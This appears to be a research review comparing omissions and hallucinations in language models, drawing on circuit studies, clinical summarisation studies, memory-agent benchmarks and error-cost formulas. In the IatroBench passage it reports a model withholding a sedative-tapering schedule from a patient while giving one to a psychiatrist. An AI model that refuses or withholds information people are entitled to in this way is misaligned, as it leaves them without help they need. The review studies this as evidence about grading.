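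Retrieval heads may explain why wording matters. *HeadMem* (2026) reports that these heads respond to words from the question and miss evidence that shares none of them. A model asked for the "discharge" reading could overlook an entry labeled "before going home", and the same heads could attend to a hard distractor that contains "discharge". Disabling 16 of these heads in a Llama model lowered its score on a 32,000-token retrieval test from 82.5 to 54.4, although the test had only 20 examples.

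### The decision to answer

Nguyen and colleagues measured the decision to answer or abstain just before a model produced its first token:

margin = highest logit among tokens that begin an answer − highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention

A positive margin means the model favors answering. The sign of the margin matched what the ten models did in 97.6% of cases. The margin does not depend on whether the answer is right, unlike the measure behind Yeom and colleagues' "commitment failures". On average, the margin was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

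To find which parts of a model control the margin, Nguyen and colleagues gave each attention head and feed-forward block an adjustable gate. Feed-forward blocks process each position separately, between the attention steps. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates toward open in one run and toward closed in another, and selected the components whose gates did not move as pushed. These components, which the researchers call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, made up a median of 5.2% of each model.

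The push to answer built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. When the model correctly abstained, the later layers then sharply reversed it. When the model answered but should have abstained, the push kept growing until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the correction was too weak to prevent the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues also amplified each half of the circuit. The table gives average error rates, with d' calculated here from those averages.

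| Version | Abstained on answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.0% | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| Answer-promoting components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% | 1.0 |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% | 1.1 |
| Separate policy trained on the circuit | 12.7% | About 25% | 1.8 |

Amplifying either half exchanged one error for the other and left d' almost unchanged. This is what moving the answering threshold would do.

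The policy in the last row is a small neural network that uses the circuit's activity to decide whether the model should answer. It reduced false abstentions 2.5-fold and raised the share of right decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%. The 25% is an estimate that assumes equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the unmodified models' figures imply. By that estimate, the policy reduced false abstentions much more than wrong decisions to answer.

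The rise in d' suggests that the models don't fully use the information they have about whether a question is answerable. Some of the gain may come from training on labeled questions from the same three datasets, since the average gain in accuracy on two new datasets was smaller, at 6.9 points. A detector trained on the models' general activations was correct about 79% of the time, so the information may not be specific to the circuit.

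The account of an early push and a late correction is probably too simple. Disabling the "commitment-promoting" components should have made models abstain more, but it made them answer more. It also made them worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so these components do more than push toward an answer. The study did not vary distractors, and it counted any attempt at an answerable question as a right decision, even if the answer was an intrusion.

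### No answer or the wrong value

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), Karim, Sheaib and colleagues distinguished failing to begin an answer from giving the wrong value. In one test, the prompt assigned "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler after each, and then asked for the first key's value. The answer came from a list of about 50 words. They counted a top choice outside the list as a failure to begin an answer, and a wrong word from the list as a "binding" error. They call both "procedural hallucinations", but the first is closer to an omission and the second is usually an intrusion.

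The kind of filler strongly affected which error Qwen2.5-3B made. One kind repeated a single token, and the other also included the competing word 12 times.

| Filler | Length in tokens | Correct | Errors with no answer begun | Errors with the wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated token | 256 | 2.6% | 79% | 21% |
| One repeated token | 512 | 0.0% | 99% | 1% |
| With the competing word | 256 | 10.7% | 35% | 65% |
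| With the competing word | 512 | 0.3% | 2% | 98% |

This fits the earlier inference that unrelated text mainly causes omissions, while lookalikes cause intrusions. But "no answer begun" includes any output that isn't on the list, even punctuation. After hundreds of copies of one token, the model may have just kept repeating it.

Another version of the test assigned a value to only one key and repeated a competing word in the filler. At 256 tokens, 99% of the errors were failures to begin an answer. The correct word ranked above every other word on the list in 91% of trials, but the model produced it in only 24%. In most of these failures, the model had evidently identified the right value but did not output it.

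Probes found similar evidence for binding errors. In the two-key test with 256 tokens of filler, a probe recovered the right word in 74% of these errors, compared with about 2% by chance. At 512 tokens, it recovered the right word in only 39%, so some of the information seems to fade with distance.

Restating the right value every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score at 1,024 tokens from 0 to 399 out of 400. This gain is useful in practice, but it doesn't show why the model failed originally, because a nearby copy is easy to use whatever the cause of the original failure. Karim and colleagues designed control tests that restated a wrong or irrelevant value but did not report the results.

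They also claim that feed-forward blocks in the last layers corrupt the answer. Their evidence is that copying the feed-forward output from runs with harmless filler into runs with competing words lowered the right word's lead in some late layers. This evidence is weak because the harmful output came from the runs without competing words.

In a more natural test with notes and multiple-choice answers, longer filler made two larger models less likely to abstain. As filler grew from 0 to 2,048 tokens, Gemma-2-9B's abstentions fell from 49% to 0% and its correct answers rose from 33% to 82%. Over the same range, Llama-3.1-8B's abstentions fell from 18.5% to 5.5% and its wrong answers rose from 38% to 51.5%. Its accuracy rose from 43.5% without filler to 57.5% with 64 tokens, but fell to 43% at 2,048 tokens. Neither model showed the increase in omissions that would be expected if filler had a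 diluting effect.

### Replacing attention

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compares models with and without attention, using five pairs of Pythia and Mamba models with similar sizes and the same training data. Pythia uses attention, while Mamba summarizes earlier text in a running state of fixed size. The researchers planted false statements, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia," among unrelated true ones. They used worked examples to tell the models to answer only from the text.

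At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the planted falsehood on 650 of 666 items and Mamba on 566. The gap was much wider at 1.4 billion, where Pythia repeated it on 648 items and Mamba on 186. Mamba could usually retrieve the planted information, since the 2.8-billion-parameter model correctly reported 7 of 8 planted true facts that it hadn't already learned. The gap also remained for facts that both models in a pair had learned.

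Sadi and colleagues present repeating the falsehood as an error, but a model that repeats it is following the text, as with Setiawan's altered passages. The attention models therefore followed the text more faithfully, while the Mamba models were more resistant to false information in it.

Mamba also repeated the planted falsehood less often as the text grew. When the text increased from 9 lines to 31, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model's rate fell from 93.7% of items to 76.3%, while the rate for Pythia at the same size fell only from 99.7% to 95.5%. Extra text can therefore weaken a model's use of its input even in a model without softmax attention. Mamba and Pythia also differ in ways other than attention. Without any document, both 2.8-billion-parameter models answered only 3 of 200 difficult factual questions correctly.

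### One cause or two

These experiments don't support the idea that omissions and hallucinations have separate internal causes. In the N-back task, the same search for a repeated letter comes before both errors, and Wu and colleagues produced both by disabling the same heads. There is a clearer distinction between how well a model separates right answers from competing content and how ready it is to answer. Removing the competing letters' identity improved the separation, while amplifying parts of the Commit-Abstain Circuit mainly changed the readiness to answer. A change in either can alter the balance between omissions and hallucinations.

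Omission and hallucination errors may not be fully independent when the filler text changes. In Karim and colleagues' tests, the type of filler affected both whether the model began an answer and which value it chose. Separate causes are therefore more plausible than a single loss of attention, but each cause contributes to both errors.

Dilution alone does not easily explain why sharpening attention helped so little, why probes could recover answers that models got wrong, or why 32,000 tokens of neutral text did almost no harm in Liu's test. It could still contribute, because Gong compared the target's attention only with its two neighbors' attention, so a target could count as found while receiving little attention overall. A better test would sharpen attention in long texts whose rival statements can be told apart from the answer, and count omissions, intrusions and inventions separately.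 Running it on several sizes of the same model would also show whether the largest N-back model's off-target attention is an exception or a change that comes with scale.

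## What the error mix means in practical use

Doctors already use language models to write notes and get advice. Several medical studies have counted both what the models left out and what they got wrong, and some have estimated how much harm each error could do.

### Missing advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. For each case, physicians rated many possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. A model made an error of commission if it recommended a harmful action and an error of omission if it left out an appropriate one. Depending on the system, following its advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

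An omission in this study is advice the model failed to give, rather than a fact it left out from a supplied text. A model would get the same score whether it overlooked a lab result or read it but failed to identify the right follow-up test. The automated grader also often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it.

The large share of omissions may partly reflect how brief the answers were. General-purpose models scored better when asked for complete recommendations, so some of the omissions probably came from brevity rather than missing knowledge. Giving no advice at all could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, and a short answer is closer to that extreme than a long one.

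The study also has some evidence on distractors. For each case, specialists approved ten changes that did not affect the right advice, such as an addition to the medical history. Every model did worse on the changed cases, but Wu and colleagues report only the overall decline, so it is unclear which type of error increased.

Users can also introduce omissions when they work from a model's output. In a randomized study of 101 physicians, those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them.

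### Both errors in clinical notes

Summarizing a consultation or chart is closer to the task of reading a supplied text. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments with different prompts and processing steps, each on 25 consultation transcripts, with GPT-4 writing the notes in most cases. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

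| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The last row is calculated from the study's counts. Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was. But omissions were so much more common that there were over three major omissions for every major hallucination.

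*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found hallucinations and omissions about equally common. Of 100 summaries written by GPT-4, 42% had at least one hallucination and 47% had at least one omission. A physician rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7, and omissions averaged 0.67, compared with 0.42 for hallucinations. Both averages are low, but the order is the opposite of that in the consultation notes, where hallucinations were more severe.

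The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes to protect patients' privacy, and 15 of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations were guesses at the missing words. One guess attributed a patient's symptoms to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine, and it received the highest harm score of any error. GPT-4 would probably hallucinate less often with complete notes.

In a third study, *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians reviewed summaries of 30 discharge letters. Missing information was the most common error. Hallucinations were most frequent in the medication section, where a wrong entry could be especially dangerous.

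Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. The rates differ partly because studies use different denominators. Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% is the share of sentences with hallucinations, while the 42% for emergency summaries is the share of whole documents with them. Per document, the two studies found nearly the same number of hallucinations, 0.42 and 0.48.

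### Do omissions deserve more attention?

Reiter argued in February 2026 that researchers neglect omissions. He searched the papers from two major language processing conferences. At ACL 2025, 96 papers mentioned hallucination and none mentioned omission. At EMNLP 2025, 64 mentioned hallucination and one mentioned omission.

These searches probably exaggerate the imbalance. Researchers also study omissions under names such as recall, coverage and completeness, and every test with a planted fact partly measures them. Still, differences in vocabulary can't easily explain a gap of 160 papers to one.

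Reiter's main evidence that omissions cause more harm than hallucinations is Wu and colleagues' study, which is about missing advice. The three studies of clinical notes are better evidence for his case, since omissions were at least as common as hallucinations in each. Their results differ on which error does more harm when it occurs. The evidence therefore supports counting omissions routinely, but it doesn't establish that a typical omission is worse than a typical hallucination.

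### Why omissions are harder to catch

Reiter also points out that omissions are harder to detect. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the average note had 29 sentences and the average transcript had 110. A doctor checking for hallucinations looks for support in the transcript for each of the 29 sentences in the note. To check for omissions, the doctor has to decide whether each of the 110 sentences in the transcript matters.

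Finding omissions takes more work the longer the source is, whereas the number of claims to check for hallucinations grows with the length of the answer. Few people would search a million tokens of text for omissions from a one-paragraph answer. A model can make its claims easier to check by citing a passage for each one, but those citations don't help readers find passages the model overlooked.

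Intrusions are in between. If a model gives 148/92 as the discharge reading, a search of the log will find that number and seem to confirm the answer. The reader has to look at the whole line to see that the reading comes from triage.

Even claims that appear in the answer are difficult to check automatically. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory and GPT-4.1-mini check each claim against the guidelines. Of the 606 flagged claims, only 284 were true hallucinations. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the true hallucinations, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. The system also rewrote flagged claims, and these rewrites introduced 35% of the genuine errors in the final answers. Running such a checker more often would catch more hallucinations, but it would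 never find an omission, because it checks only the claims in the answer.

The number of omissions found can also depend heavily on the scoring rules. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored answers to 60 medical scenarios separately for harm from what they said and harm from what they left out. One grading model, Claude Opus 4.6, found harmful omissions in 551 answers. A second, Gemini 3 Flash, used a different procedure and scored 477 of those answers zero for omission harm.

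Two physicians using the second model's scoring rules agreed with that model about as well as with each other, so Gringras blames the rules. Opus was also one of the models under test, so its scores aren't a neutral standard. Many of the omissions were information that a model could provide but withheld. For example, Opus gave a psychiatrist a schedule for reducing a sedative but refused to give one to a patient. The study is therefore useful evidence about grading but not about how well models read.

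### Agents with long memories

An assistant that has talked with someone for months usually can't reread every conversation before it replies, so it relies on a memory system that stores past messages or facts, retrieves some of them, and passes them to the model that answers. A detail can disappear at any of these steps, and the user would see the same wrong answer in each case.

In *LAZYMEM*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their system, which retrieves 50 messages, adds the messages around them, and has an editing model keep and shorten whatever is relevant. A separate model, the same in every test, then answers from the edited text. The researchers compared a 4-billion-parameter editor they had trained for the job with a 32-billion-parameter editor given only instructions. Three people assigned each error to the first step that failed.

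| Test | Editor | Retrieval | Editing | Answering | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, 100 questions | 4B | 0 | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| LongMemEval, 100 questions | 32B | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| LoCoMo, 314 questions | 4B | 24 | 12 | 24 | 60 |
| LoCoMo, 314 questions | 32B | 26 | 8 | 28 | 62 |

The larger editor lost fewer details on both tests. On LoCoMo this didn't reduce the total number of errors, because most came from retrieval or answering, and a larger editor can't restore a message that the search didn't find.

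The smaller editor's typical mistake was to keep the right message but omit details that seemed minor. The answering model later needed those details to combine information from several conversations. On LongMemEval questions of this kind, the smaller editor had nine editing losses and the larger editor had two.

The larger editor may have kept more details simply because it cut less text, so model size may not be the whole explanation. On LongMemEval, it passed on an average of 1,041 tokens, about five times the smaller editor's 213.

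Removing distractors did not help much by itself. When the answering model read 50 retrieved messages unedited, it answered 75% of LongMemEval questions and 66% of LoCoMo questions correctly. When the smaller editor shortened those messages first, accuracy was 77% and 63%. The editor may have removed useful details along with the distractors. Adding the two messages on each side of every retrieved one raised accuracy to 85% and 68%.

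*MEMTRACE* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 failures, 40 from each of four memory systems. One system, Mem0, stores facts extracted from conversations. It tended to keep general information about the user but drop fine details. It also sometimes changed a memory's date without changing its content, which could cause an intrusion later.

Another system, EverMemOS, rarely lost facts during extraction but had trouble combining and counting them when it answered. If a user asks how many trips they took and the model overlooks one, the count is wrong for the same reason a list would be incomplete. All four systems sometimes failed at the answering step even though the model had all the evidence it needed.

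Deng and colleagues also had two models diagnose the failures. GPT-4.1 mini was more likely than GPT-5.4 to mistake a hard distractor among the retrieved memories for the missing evidence, and so to conclude that retrieval had worked. This is consistent with larger models resisting hard distractors better, but GPT-5.4 is also newer, which could explain the difference.

Knowing which step failed made repairs more effective. Rewriting the prompts for the faulty steps raised Mem0's score on LoCoMo from 59% to 67%, while rewriting prompts without a diagnosis lowered it to 45%.

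These studies provide little evidence about fabrication, and Deng and colleagues excluded unanswerable questions. *HaluMem* (2025), a test of memory systems, separates the share of questions a system answers wrongly from the share it leaves unanswered because a memory is missing. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) instead defines the hallucination rate as the share of incorrect responses that are not refusals. A system can lower this rate, like AA-Omniscience's, by wrongly refusing more often, even if it gives just as many wrong answers.

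### Base rates and costs

A short formula extends the earlier comparison of the cautious and eager models to any mix of questions. If u is the share of unanswerable questions, g the grounding error and f the fabrication rate, then

total error rate = (1 − u) · g + u · f

Suppose model A answers 91% of answerable questions correctly and fabricates on 3% of unanswerable ones, while model B answers 90% correctly and fabricates on 50%. These rates come from RIKER, where models with similar grounding often fabricated at very different rates.

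| Share of questions that are unanswerable | Model A's error rate | Model B's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 30.0% |

When half the questions have no answer in the text, model B makes five times as many errors, although its grounding error is only one point higher.

The two errors may also have different costs. If a grounding error costs 1 unit and a fabrication costs r units, then

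average cost per question = (1 − u) · g + u · f · r

With r = 5 and 5% of questions unanswerable, the weighted error total for 100 questions is about 9 units with model A and 22 with model B. Changing r changes the size of this gap, but model A's total stays lower because it makes fewer errors of both types.

Costs can decide the choice when each model is better on one error. In Lewis's tests, for example, Qwen3.5-27B had a grounding error of 4.8% and a fabrication rate of 8.2%, against 0.3% and 28.4% for its successor, Qwen3.6-27B. The newer model has a lower average cost only if the share of unanswerable questions is below

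4.5 / (4.5 + 20.2 · r)

where 4.5 and 20.2 are the differences between the models' two rates, in percentage points.

| Relative cost of a fabrication (r) | Basis | Newer model is better below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | Average harm scores for the emergency summaries | 26% unanswerable |
| 1 | Equal costs | 18% unanswerable |
| 2.6 | Share of major errors in the consultation notes | 8% unanswerable |

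The clinical figures are only examples of the harm errors might cause, since errors from a model that answers questions about leases have different consequences. But they show how much the choice can depend on an estimate of harm that differed between two careful studies.

The harm an error does also depends on whether someone catches it. Suppose reviewers notice 80% of fabrications and only 20% of omissions, and all the grounding errors are omissions. A fabrication that would do 2.6 times as much harm as an omission if neither were noticed then does, on average, 2.6 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.65, times as much. The newer model is now the better choice until about 26% of questions are unanswerable, instead of 8%. Easy detection can therefore justify using a model that fabricates more, provided that people actually check its answers.

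### What a change between versions can reveal

When a new version has a different error mix, either its answering threshold has moved or it has become better or worse at detecting whether the documents contain the answer. To find out which, testers can measure the omission rate on answerable questions and the fabrication rate on unanswerable ones, using the same documents, prompt and reasoning setting for both versions. If one rate falls and the other rises, the threshold has probably moved. If both fall, detection has improved. If only one changes, or the changes differ greatly in size, calculating d' and the threshold helps separate the causes.

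If every grounding error is counted as an omission, d' is 3.1 for the older Qwen model and 3.3 for the newer one. The threshold fell from 1.4 to 0.6 standard deviations above the "absent" mean. The newer model is therefore slightly better at detecting whether an answer is present, but it gives an answer on much weaker evidence. An instruction not to invent answers might partly correct this, as it did for ChatGPT-5-mini, but with more omissions.

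In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, using several cooperating agents instead of a single model lowered the hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%, averaged over six models. Raising or lowering a threshold alone would not reduce both rates.

Error rates in summaries are harder to interpret because the length of the summaries can change too. In the emergency department study, 64% of GPT-3.5's summaries contained a hallucination and 50% had an omission, compared with 42% and 47% of GPT-4's. GPT-4's summaries were also shorter, with a median of 235 words compared with about 370. If hallucinations occurred at random at a constant rate per word, the shorter length alone would have reduced the share of summaries with a hallucination to about 48%. But shorter summaries should omit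 more, and slightly fewer of GPT-4's had an omission, so GPT-4 was probably also better at selecting what to include.

The proportion of errors of each type can be misleading without the error rates. Over one series of prompt changes, Asgari and colleagues reduced omissions from 191 to 54 and hallucinations from 4 to 3. Hallucinations' share of all errors rose from 2% to 5%, even though both types of error became less common. In another experiment, having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note increased hallucinations from 9 to 54 and omissions from 138 to 235. Each experiment covered only 25 notes, so small differences mean little, but these increases are large.

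Developers of note-taking tools could measure omission and hallucination rates without writing a separate test. Some of Asgari and colleagues' prompts gave the model a template and told it to write "not mentioned" wherever the transcript lacked the information. Each field works like a question that the consultation may or may not answer. Doctors could count how often the model filled in a field that should have read "not mentioned", and how often it wrote "not mentioned" when the patient had given the answer.
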